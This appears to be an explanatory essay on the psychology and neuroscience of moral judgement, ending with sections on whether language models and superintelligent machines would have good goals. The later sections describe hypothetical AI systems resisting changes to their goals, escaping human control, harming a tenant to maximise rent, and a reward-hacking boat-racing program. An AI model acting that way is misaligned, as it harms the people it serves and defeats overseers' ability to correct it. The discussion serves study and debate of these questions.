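Psychopaths often behave badly without any known injury, and psychopathic traits hardly correlate with intelligence. The question of whether they lack moral judgement or only moral motivation depends partly on whether they can tell moral rules, such as the one against hitting, from conventional ones, such as the one against talking in class. Turiel's studies showed that young children usually can.

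In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders could not reliably make this distinction. *Psychopaths and blame* notes that his sample was small and that the psychopaths, surprisingly, tended to say that breaking any rule would be wrong whatever the authorities said. One explanation is that they lack empathy, so the victim's pain does not make hitting stand out from talking in class. But someone without empathy might be expected to treat both rules as mere conventions rather than as binding. A simpler explanation is that offenders who hope for release have a reason to sound strict.

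Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove that incentive. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that half would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked which ones, so the prisoners could not call everything wrong. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict performance, although some of their component traits did. Prisoners with higher IQs did better, so on this task intelligence predicted moral judgement better than the overall psychopathy score did.

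The new method also has a weakness, because a prisoner who knows what other people think can sort the acts correctly even if he disagrees with them. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that addressed this by asking some participants for their own view of various dilemmas and others for society's view. The study suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ somewhat in both their own standards and their understanding of society's.

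Most early studies using tasks like Kohlberg's also found no deficit in psychopaths' moral reasoning. So psychopathy looks more like a failure of motivation than a loss of moral knowledge, and is poor evidence for a damaged faculty of moral judgement. The motivational failure is not purely moral either, since many psychopaths are also impulsive and learn slowly from punishment, which harms them as well as their victims.

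### Moral judgement in the scanner

Patients are rare and their injuries are seldom confined to one area, so researchers also look for moral mechanisms in healthy brains. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany activity in nearby brain cells. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people while they considered 60 dilemmas. Personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, produced more activity than impersonal ones in areas associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, and less in areas associated with working memory.

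Greene concluded that a quick emotional response against pushing the man competes with slower reasoning that five lives outweigh one. Koenigs and colleagues' patients seemed to confirm this, since they lacked the emotional response and more often chose to save the larger number. But *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* reports an objection based on the same patients. Their damage apparently extended into a region that Greene associates with reasoning, so if he were right about that region, they should have been less inclined to save the larger number.

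More generally, it is difficult to infer a mental process from where brain activity appears. If an area is active both when people are afraid and when they consider the footbridge case, they may not be feeling fear in the second case, because the area may be involved in several mental processes. Comparisons between moral and other tasks also pick up differences that have nothing to do with morality. *Moral judgment modulation by disgust priming via altered fronto-temporal functional connectivity* found more activity during moral than non-moral choices across large parts of the brain, including the visual cortex, which is not thought to be responsible for moral judgment.

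The choice of task matters too. Sevinc and Spreng (2014), in *Contextual and Perceptual Brain Processes Underlying Moral Cognition*, drew on 40 studies and separated those in which people reasoned about a moral problem from those in which they only saw something morally upsetting. We may learn little about one kind of task from studies of the other.

Brain scans are more informative when researchers vary one quantity and look for activity that changes with it. Amitai Shenhav and Greene did this in 2010 by asking people to imagine steering a rescue boat. Participants could save one person for certain, or turn towards a larger group that they might not reach in time. A 50% chance of saving ten people, for example, has an expected value of five lives. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with this expected value, much as it varies with the value of uncertain sums of money in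 other experiments. This fits the evidence from patients who failed at both gambling and dilemmas. Shenhav and Greene later proposed that the area combines different considerations into an overall judgement. Hu and Jiang (2014) discuss this work in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, but argue that the area's precise role is still unclear.

### One function, many mechanisms

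In 2012 Liane Young, another of Hauser's former collaborators, reviewed the imaging research with James Dungan in the article *Where in the Brain Is Morality? Everywhere and Maybe Nowhere*. They argued that moral judgement involves areas all over the brain, but that nobody had found one that served morality alone. The areas that studies repeatedly identified were those that people use for emotion and for working out what others think.

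An fMRI scan could miss a small mechanism dedicated to morality, because each point in the image covers hundreds of thousands of brain cells, and cells used only for morality might be mixed in with others. A newer method partly overcomes this problem by training a computer to recognise patterns of activity across many points.

In 2023, Frederic Hopp and colleagues scanned the brains of 64 people as they judged short descriptions of wrongdoing. Some acts broke one of Haidt's moral foundations, such as loyalty or purity, and others broke only a social convention. Violations of every foundation produced more activity than violations of convention in areas used for understanding other minds. But the researchers could also use a computer to identify which foundation an act had broken from the pattern of activity across the cortex, and these patterns varied with people's politics.

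The separate patterns support Haidt's idea of separate moral systems less than they seem to, because a story about betraying a team differs from one about eating something disgusting in many ways besides the type of wrong. The patterns also vary with people's politics, as we would expect if experience had shaped them. And the activity common to all the foundations was in brain areas that are also used for things other than moral judgment.

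A moral faculty might still consist of connections between brain regions that it shares with other abilities. Ryan Darby and colleagues (2018) studied 17 people who had begun committing crimes after a brain injury. No single region was damaged in all of them, but every injury was in a place normally connected to the same network. These cases suggest an organised set of mechanisms for moral conduct, but they don't show that the network serves only morality, because it included regions that people use to value things and to understand other minds.

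Greene has since drawn a conclusion close to Johnson's. In *The Rise of Moral Cognition* (2015), he argues that a shared function unifies moral thinking, rather than a shared mechanism, and compares morality to the category of vehicles. A sailing boat and a motorcycle are both vehicles because they carry people around, but mechanically the motorcycle has more in common with a lawnmower. Greene thinks the function of morality is to make cooperation possible. This would explain why moral judgement is worth studying as a subject even if the brain has no separate system for it.

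If Greene is right, brain damage should disturb moral judgement and conduct in several different ways, and each disturbance should come with problems outside morality. The patients described here fit this prediction. If there were a moral faculty with its own place in the brain, an occasional stroke or tumour should destroy it and spare everything else. Neurologists have studied patients with frontal damage closely since Harlow's report on Gage, and none of the well-known cases is like that.

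## Can general-purpose learning produce moral judgement?

Children draw moral distinctions that nobody explains to them, such as the one between causing harm and allowing it. Defenders of a moral faculty take this as a sign of innate knowledge. If ordinary learning can extract the same distinctions from the instructions and scoldings that children actually get, there is much less need for an innate faculty to explain them. Machines provide another test, because engineers know which learning methods they used to train the machines.

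### How far does a rule reach?

In *Rational Rules* (2021), Shaun Nichols argues that people learn moral rules by general-purpose statistical reasoning. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues had taken the central idea from research on how people learn words. Someone who hears the made-up word "fep" applied to three Dalmatians will usually take it to mean Dalmatians, because if it meant dogs in general, the examples would probably include other breeds.

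Suppose a girl is working out her family's rule about mess. A narrow rule would forbid making a mess, and would cover four kinds of act: dropping crumbs, spilling drinks, treading in mud and drawing on the table. A broad rule would also forbid leaving a mess that somebody else had made, which adds another four. She sees three people get told off, each for a mess of their own. Both rules fit. But if every kind of offence is equally likely to come up, each example had a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and only 1/8 under the broad one. For all three examples, the ratio is

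(1/4)³ ÷ (1/8)³ = (1/64) ÷ (1/512) = 8

The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If the girl began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9. Statisticians call this the size principle. Among the rules that fit the examples, the one that covers least gets the most support, and its lead grows with every further example. But if her mother then scolds her for walking past her brother's crumbs, she has to give up the narrow rule.

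Harm that people cause is a subset of the harm that they cause or allow, so the principle could explain how children learn to distinguish causing harm from allowing it. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) applies the same reasoning to intended and foreseen harm. For example, one boy makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, and another sets off the fire alarm knowing that it will make her cry. A child who hears adults condemn only the first sort of act should infer that the rule covers only intended harm. The child would then draw the distinction between means and side effects that Mikhail attributes to a moral grammar, without having been taught it.

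In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) note that people who see a single violation often assume that the rule forbids causing the outcome but not allowing it. They suggest that people have learned many rules of this type and expect the next one to be similar, though the bias could also be innate. They found that teaching people three rules that also forbade allowing the outcome changed what they expected of a new rule, which supports the learning explanation.

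The calculation about the messy kitchen assumes that the examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. Parents might scold children for making messes mainly because they notice spilt milk more readily than a child's failure to wipe it up. The girl would then hear much the same scoldings under either rule and have little reason to prefer the narrow one. May adds that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are unintended or are failures to act, so a theory of moral learning also has to explain how people acquire broad rules.

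### Hibbles and Glerks

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people are sensitive to the size of the group a rule might cover. They showed 480 adults an island, shared in most versions by two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore ribbons. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, each labelled as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

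If Glerks make up a fifth of the island and the rule applies to everyone, it is a remarkable coincidence that all four offenders are Glerks. The odds favour a Glerks-only rule by (1/0.2)⁴, or 625 to 1. The coincidence is much smaller if Glerks make up four-fifths of the island.

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Odds in favour of a rule for that group only | Probability of a rule for everyone, for a learner who starts out neutral | Adults who applied the rule to the other group |
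|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but much less than they should have. Seven- and eight-year-olds also took account of the proportions, restricting the rule to the offenders' group in 33% of trials when that group was a small minority and in 18% when it was a large majority. Five- and six-year-olds usually extended the rule beyond the offenders' group in both cases, although the rules they gave in their own words varied somewhat with the numbers.

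Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason as Bayesians who start out expecting rules to apply to everyone. Their results are good evidence against the view that people automatically assume a rule is for one tribe only. But no single starting expectation fits all the results. To end up at 28% after evidence of 625 to 1, the average adult would have had to begin 99.6% sure that the rule was for everyone. To end up at 48% in the last row, she would have had to begin only about 69% sure. Participants were assigned to the conditions at random, so starting expectations should have been about the same in each. Probably many participants took only rough account of the proportions, and some ignored them. The experiment therefore shows that people can infer a rule's scope from evidence, which is what matters for the dispute about a moral faculty. It does not show that they do so by anything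 like Bayes's theorem.

### Learning a rule and accepting it

Fu agrees with Nichols that people acquire morality by general learning, but denies that the learning is Bayesian. One objection is that wearing a ribbon isn't a moral matter, and that spotting a rule is different from adopting it or wanting to enforce it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Turnbull had worked out the scope of the rule as a Mbuti child would have to, but presumably didn't adopt it. The size principle might explain how both learned the rule, but not why only the child accepted it. Prinz's account of how children come to feel guilt could explain the child's acceptance, and it too relies only on general abilities.

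Fu also doubts that people are good enough at statistics. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a bright former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But people who get such a puzzle wrong may still make good statistical inferences without noticing, as they seem to when they learn words.

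Moral beliefs are often part of how people see themselves, and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that people treat evidence against such beliefs as a threat. Fu imagines Alexander, who thinks he is the best epistemologist in the field. When his friend Emma finds serious problems in his argument, he thinks less of Emma and even more of himself. A Bayesian would have lowered his opinion of his own work. This is a stronger objection, but it concerns how adults defend the beliefs they have, and Nichols is mainly explaining how children acquire theirs. Adults also change their minds. May points out that Americans of many ages, ethnic groups and denominations became more accepting of gay people within a few decades. He thinks many of them found they could not respect their own daughter's relationship while condemning others like it. That is ordinary reasoning about consistency, though it does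 not involve the size principle.

Fu's last objection is that expectations about groups appear early. In one study, 17-month-old infants already expected members of a group to support each other, years before children in the ribbon experiment made much use of the proportions. This suggests that children begin with some assumptions about groups, although expecting group members to help each other isn't the same as knowing whom a rule applies to.

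### Habits and plans

In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently proposed a different kind of general learning. Research on how people and other animals pursue rewards had identified two systems for deciding what to do. A habit-like system stores a value for each act and adjusts that value after every good or bad result. A planning system uses knowledge of the world to predict an act's outcome, and values the act accordingly.

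The habit-like system can follow a very simple formula:

new value = old value + *a* × (result − old value)

Here *a* is the speed of learning. For example, a boy might at first assign a value of 0 to pushing other children. Every push ends in tears and a scolding, a result worth −10 to him. If *a* is 0.5, the value of pushing falls to −5 after one push, −7.5 after two and −8.75 after three. From then on, pushing seems bad to him whatever it would achieve on a particular occasion.

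When he later reads about the man on the footbridge, his planning system calculates that pushing would save four lives on balance, but his habit-like system assigns the push a negative value. Throwing a switch has no such history, so no negative value counts against the planning system's result. On this account, two general learning systems produce the two verdicts without a moral principle.

Cushman and three colleagues had found some evidence for this in 2012. They asked people to perform pretend violence, such as hitting an experimenter's "leg" with a hammer when the leg was really a pipe inside his trousers. The participants knew that nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels still constricted, a sign of stress, more than when they watched someone else do it or did something physically similar but innocuous. A system that evaluated only outcomes would not have treated the pretend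 violence as bad.

Ned and Oscar are harder to explain, because they throw the same switch. Cushman suggested that planners divide a task into smaller goals, and that these goals can also acquire habit-like values. Unlike Oscar, Ned has to make hitting a man with the trolley one of his goals. Cushman uses the same distinction as Mikhail, but derives it from the way people plan anything.

Nichols thinks learned values can't be the whole explanation. Fu illustrates the point with a week of rain, which most people think is bad but nobody thinks is wrong or wants to punish. Nichols also observes that parents tell children the rule, and rarely train them as experimenters train rats, with a shock in one corner of the cage. May replies that children probably need to learn both from rules and from experience. Parents say "don't lie" but seldom list the exceptions, so children learn about white lies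 when nobody punishes them for praising an ugly jumper. May's suggestion is plausible, and it would also explain why people sometimes feel uneasy about acts that break no rule they accept.

### Machines trained on human verdicts

May suggests that artificial intelligence could count against Nichols's theory if machines failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them. In *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), Howard and Muntean argue that engineers should not build moral agents out of rules, and propose an early design that learns by finding patterns in data about what people do. In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, Muntean and Howard (2016) describe the agent's task as learning from examples to class actions as morally right, wrong or neutral, and then acting consistently with those examples in new situations.

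The design combines neural networks with evolutionary computation. A program generates many small networks with different connections and checks how well each classifies the examples. It keeps the best, makes altered copies of them, and repeats this for many generations. Howard and Muntean take their test case from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who imagined 50 people in a lifeboat with room for ten more and a hundred swimmers begging to get in. They hope their agent will develop stable dispositions comparable to virtues. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) also proposes a virtue-based design and points out the problems of using ethical theories to build machines.

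Howard and Muntean cite Johnson's article against a moral faculty and Kitcher's *The Ethical Project*. Their design suits Johnson's view because nothing in its learning method is specifically moral. They discuss extending it to NEAT, a technique its inventors had used to balance poles on a moving cart. But one lifeboat example is very different from everyday morality. An agent that learns from typical behaviour will also learn typical faults. If every dairy in a town watered down its milk, the agent would class this as normal.

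Delphi, a much larger attempt, was a language model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle trained in 2021 on about 1.7 million moral judgements by ordinary people. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. Human raters agreed with roughly 92% of its answers on a test set. When the public tried it online, they found that it labelled genocide as okay if it made everybody happy. Delphi had learned a good deal about how details change a verdict, but a cheerful phrase could still reverse its verdict on mass killing. General-purpose language models, which learn to predict text of all kinds, have since made such specialised systems largely obsolete.

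### Are language models only copying us?

Fu argues against domain specificity using the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, a general-purpose language model. Fu takes the standard for handling norms from the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who hold that a mind must notice when a norm applies, work out what it requires, store it, and be motivated to follow it or make others follow it.

ChatGPT recognised the standard trolley problem and described what different ethical theories would recommend, but Fu concedes that this might have been mere association. Fu therefore disguised the problem as one about a kindergarten teacher who has one sweet and can give it either to one child or to five children in another room. ChatGPT advised the teacher on how to be fair to all six, rather than treating this as another trolley case. When Fu described an act of plagiarism without naming it, ChatGPT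 identified it as plagiarism, called it dishonest, and recommended retracting the paper and apologising.

Fu also compares two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI described. The early version recognised that a request about killing people was immoral but answered it anyway. The released version, which had more training based on human feedback, refused. Fu infers that learning from text is not enough, and accepts that even the released version has no emotions and perhaps no agency. The evidence therefore concerns moral judgement and does not show whether such a system has any moral motivation.

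A language model's moral judgements might depend on the innate faculty of the people it learned from, including the trainers who rated its answers, even though it could not have copied the answer to Fu's question about the sweet, which nobody had written down. Similarly, someone born without a sense of smell can learn from books that sour milk and old fish stink, and can guess correctly that old prawns do too. The books contain this information only because their authors could smell, so the correct guess doesn't show that other people manage without smell receptors.

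This reply blocks any inference from language models to how morality began. It is less effective against a claim about how children learn, because children are also surrounded by people who already make moral judgements. If a general learner can learn the distinction between means and side effects from other people's judgements, perhaps a child can too, and the argument that children know more than they could have learned is much weaker.

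The bigger weakness in Fu's argument is that language models learn from far more language than children do. By one common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much. Those texts include philosophy papers on double effect and law reports on intent, which three-year-olds haven't read. So language models show that general learning can produce moral verdicts from an enormous amount of text, but they don't yet show that it can do so from a child's experience. Researchers could test that by training a model on no more speech than a child hears, with explicit discussions of intention and blame removed.

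### Looking inside the models

A general learning method can still produce specialised parts, just as learning to read seems to give people some machinery for reading. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a technique from brain research to look for such parts in language models. They identified the units that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Switching off a few of these units badly damaged a model's command of language, while switching off randomly chosen units did little. Some of the models, but not all, also had units that specialised in reasoning or in understanding other people.

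Moral concepts appear to be more spread out. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, for traces of Haidt's moral foundations. Different foundations, such as care and loyalty, corresponded to partly distinct patterns of activity across many layers of the network. Strengthening one of these patterns shifted the model's answers in the expected direction. As with the brain scans from which a computer could identify the foundation an act had violated, the patterns may partly reflect subject matter.

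Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported a sharper division in 2025. They found one direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to how harmful a request is, and another that corresponds to refusing it. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction made the model treat innocent requests as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction made the model refuse without changing its internal assessment of the harm. A model can therefore classify a request as harmful and still comply, much as the early GPT-4 did, so in these systems something like judgement does not always determine conduct. However, "harmful" in such experiments mostly means what companies train their models to refuse, which is only a small part of morality.

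Models are easier to study than patients because researchers can switch off exactly the units they choose and then test every other ability. They could look for a model that loses moral judgement but keeps its other abilities, a pattern that none of the well-known patients shows. If they found one, the network would have learned a mechanism dedicated to morality, since nobody designs these networks with a moral part.

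## Would a highly intelligent machine have good goals?

Engineers do not build a moral part into language models, yet the models can give sensible moral verdicts. If people have no moral faculty either, as Johnson argues, it is tempting to think that morality comes with intelligence and that a highly intelligent machine would be good without anyone having to make it so. The argument runs as follows:

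1. People think about moral questions with general cognition, the same abilities they use for other questions.
2. A machine at least as intelligent as a person would have general cognition.
3. So it would be morally competent.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects the conclusion but grants that it has some appeal. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence gave them moral insight. Many of those who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish and would have lost their posts anyway. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, publicly supported Hitler from 1924. Hermann Göring scored 138 on the IQ test that the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg.

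### Where the analogy breaks down

"General cognition" means different things in the two premises. In the first, it covers the abilities that Johnson thinks people use for moral judgement, which include anger, sympathy and attachment. In the second, it means whatever allows a machine to solve many kinds of problem, which a machine might do without feeling anything. Even people can keep a high IQ after losing much of their capacity for guilt and empathy, as some patients with damage to the front of the brain do.

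People also depend on each other. A boy who hits his sister needs his parents to stop being angry with him, and a farmer who cheats his neighbours may need their help at the next harvest. A machine that needs nobody's affection or help lacks both of these reasons to learn to behave.

Even a machine that made good moral judgements might not act on them. Suppose a landlord has a machine manage his flats, and its only goal is to collect as much rent as possible. In January, a tenant with pneumonia falls behind on her rent. The machine judges that evicting her would be wrong and can explain why better than most people could, but it files the eviction papers anyway because a healthy tenant would pay more.

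Finally, intelligence and morality may go together in people because of our evolutionary history, which machines don't share. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an artificial mind could have motives far less like ours than an alien's. The alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and its young, and if its species was social, it might resent freeloaders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these.

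*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws a different lesson from evolution, arguing that an animal's intelligence cannot be separated from its values because what it learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But this is as true of tigers as of people, and tigers learn to catch deer. So the argument may show that intelligent animals always value something, but it doesn't show that their values are good.

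Machines trained on human writing inherit something from human history, because the writing is full of people's moral reactions. They could learn from it what people find cruel, and also how swindlers choose their victims. How they use either kind of knowledge depends on their goals.

Part of the argument still holds, since language models already make moral judgements without engineers having to build them a dedicated moral module. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites these models' high degree of moral understanding in response to an older worry that a machine would carry out a badly worded instruction literally. For example, a machine that understands people would know that someone who asks it to stop a baby crying does not want it to smother the baby. This understanding is an advantage if the machine's goal is to do what people want.

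### The orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental intelligence. If we draw a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, almost every point represents a possible agent, including a brilliant one that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

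He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An intelligent machine that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a possible combination can still be rare. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis modestly, as the claim that making a machine very good at reasoning about means and ends doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or anything else in particular. That claim is enough to block the argument by analogy, but it doesn't establish how likely bad goals are.

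*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* argues first that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. It then argues that if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, they can build one with any goal, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. Bostrom is more cautious about the practical side and warns that giving a superintelligence a goal of our choosing may not be easy.

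Bostrom also argues that the thesis does not depend on any particular theory of moral motivation. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, moral knowledge alone would never give a machine good goals. Bostrom argues that even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them.

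Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than a slight headache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the man intelligent, because he might be an excellent planner who quickly finds the best surgeon available on a Tuesday.

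### Why a machine might keep a bad goal

An intelligent agent usually has a reason not to change its final goals. Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he lost that desire, he might join the other side, which would be bad for the team. Similarly, the landlord's machine could foresee that it would collect less rent if it came to care about the tenants. Since it cares only about rent, it has a reason to avoid that change.

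There are exceptions here too. Bostrom points out that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a hypothetical machine whose only goal is more paperclips. It comes under the control of a stronger machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems. The stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the other adopts its goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip machine changes its goal because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence.

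So a machine could adopt better goals because doing so served its old ones. But that would depend on what others could offer or threaten, and the stronger machine could just as easily have demanded a worse goal.

### Does the argument for danger confuse two kinds of intelligence?

Bostrom and others use the orthogonality thesis to argue that superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of humans in virtually every domain, could threaten humanity's survival. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument's two premises are both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

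| | Superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would escape human control | Any level of intelligence can go with any goal |
|---|---|---|
| **General intelligence**, including the ability to reflect on goals | True | Doubtful, because the machine could think better of a bad goal |
| **Instrumental intelligence** | Doubtful, because the machine might never look beyond its task | True |

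AlphaGo can beat the best human players at the board game Go, but it is no threat because it knows nothing beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version. People who fear such machines expect it to think of robbing a bank so that it can bribe its opponent to lose. They don't seem to expect it to think that winning by superior play is more honourable, or that some things matter more than Go. But an adult playing chess with a child can see that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and so let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think beyond the board to plan a bank robbery should be unable to make similar judgements.

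The best reply is that the machine could have all these thoughts and still not act on them. In Häggström's example, it could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and do it anyway, because it cares about Go and not about the commandments. An atheist can likewise know that Jewish law forbids pork and still eat it. Dung similarly replies that the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to be better than anyone else at moral reasoning.

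Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply by asking whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, and whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. Their second question changes the subject, because the landlord's machine lacks only *moral* motivation and is highly motivated to collect rent.

Their argument is stronger when they point out that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. Dung suggests comparing a machine's final goal to the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. But hunger strikers have starved to death for causes they adopted as adults, so people's behaviour doesn't depend only on such drives. The comparison doesn't explain how people come to have those other aims, or why a machine could not.

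Dewey's example of the woman walking to the lake suggests a better explanation. She gave up her goal because she also cared about not getting hurt. People have many concerns and can use one to criticise another, as when a businessman drops a profitable deal after imagining his daughter reading about it. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no other concern it could use to criticise that goal.

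But real machines may not have one simple goal. A machine trained to be helpful, honest and profitable might come to care about all three to some extent, and reflection could then lead it to decide that honesty matters more than profit, or less. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that intelligent machines might revise their goals, but they give no reason to expect the revisions to be improvements unless the machine already has some decent concerns.

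### Learning about people and caring about them

According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. Responsiveness to ethics could then be "a deep feature of artificial systems with high general intelligence", and removing it would damage the rest of the system. Dung takes Railton to mean that a superintelligence would normally become moral as it learned, though Railton does not claim that it must.

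The idea is somewhat plausible, because the same facts often matter for moral goals and for other goals. A machine that directs work on a building site has to notice that a worker is exhausted, whether its goal is to protect him or to finish the roof on time.

Dung replies that the ability to notice such things is not a motive to act well, since a torturer has to notice pain as reliably as a nurse does. This answers Railton if machines can acquire the ability without caring about others, but perhaps they can't. Children may learn to understand other people partly because they care about them, and a learner who didn't care might never pay enough attention. Dung accepts that it would be a problem for the orthogonality thesis if an agent needed particular final goals to learn certain abilities.

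Psychopathic traits hardly correlate with intelligence, so people can evidently learn a great deal with little concern for others, although Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence for a link. Patients with ventromedial damage are better evidence. They make poor decisions about money and apartments as well as about people, which suggests that human planning needs a working ability to value things. But someone can value money and apartments without valuing other people. Language models also learn about grief and fear by processing what people have written, which is very different from how children learn about them.

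### If morality is objective

Perhaps a superintelligence would discover what is right, as it might discover a theorem, and act accordingly. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) considered this and other objections to Bostrom's view and judged them "far from conclusive". In his later paper, he explains that this objection requires three claims to be true: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

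Two of these claims are close to positions covered by the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers. Dung reports the survey's results for metaethicists, who study the nature of moral claims. Moral internalism is the view that judging that you ought to do something is necessarily connected to being motivated to do it, or to having a reason to. Externalists deny this.

| | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite view | Other |
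|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral realism** | 65.35% | 25.88% (anti-realism) | 11.40% |
| **Moral internalism** | 41.18% | 44.80% (externalism) | 16.74% |

Each view is fairly popular, but the argument depends on both. If metaethicists' opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27% (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both views. The true share is probably lower, because Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. The share must be at least 6.5%, since the two percentages add up to 106.5%. A vote can't settle the question, but anyone who relies on this argument to keep people safe is relying on a combination of views that most specialists probably don't hold.

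Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and other motives can outweigh them. A machine might be neither normal nor rational in the required sense. Dung nevertheless assumes the strongest version and argues that even this would not make a superintelligence safe, because internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgement. Similarly, nobody can know something false, by definition. If Anna is sure that her train leaves at noon but it leaves at eleven, the definition implies that she didn't know the departure time, but it doesn't change when the train leaves. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies that the machine's statement did not express a genuine moral judgement, but it doesn't prevent the killing.

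This reply succeeds against anyone who relies on internalism alone. A Kantian could answer that a truly intelligent being would have to make genuine moral judgements, and so would be motivated by them. Dung denies that intelligence is what amoral people lack, but a Kantian thinks that reason itself tells us how to act, so the two disagree about what intelligence includes. Bostrom doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because if genuine moral judgement requires some further faculty of reason, a machine could lack that faculty and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

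Even a machine that discovered the moral truth and lived by it might not be good for people. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks lists three assumptions behind the hope that more intelligent machines will be more moral:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
2. The true ones are good for human beings when machines apply them.
3. Machines that know about morality will choose to act on it rather than on other considerations.

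The second assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose the truth is that everyone should maximise pleasure. Häggström describes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might then convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom considers a compromise that would leave the Milky Way for us and convert almost everything else. Hendrycks thinks that any of the three assumptions could be true, but that it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all of them. If each independently had a 70% chance of being true, there would be about a 34% chance that all three were true.

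Häggström also mentions a middle position, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. If a machine's goals change over time, they might settle into one of a limited number of final states, just as rain falling on a mountain range ends up in one of a few seas. Intelligence would then rule out many goals without guaranteeing a good one, and a machine's first goals would matter because they would determine which final state it reached.

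### From rewards to goals

Dung spends most of his article answering objections to the orthogonality thesis, but he also finds some evidence for it in how engineers train machines. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and a formula called the reward function scores the results. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The same methods can make a program excellent at maximising almost any reward function, though there are limits, such as that rewards can't be too rare. Dung infers that a machine's skill is independent of its final goal.

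He mentions programs that earn high scores in absurd ways. In 2016, OpenAI trained one to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it drove its boat in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more on average than human players.

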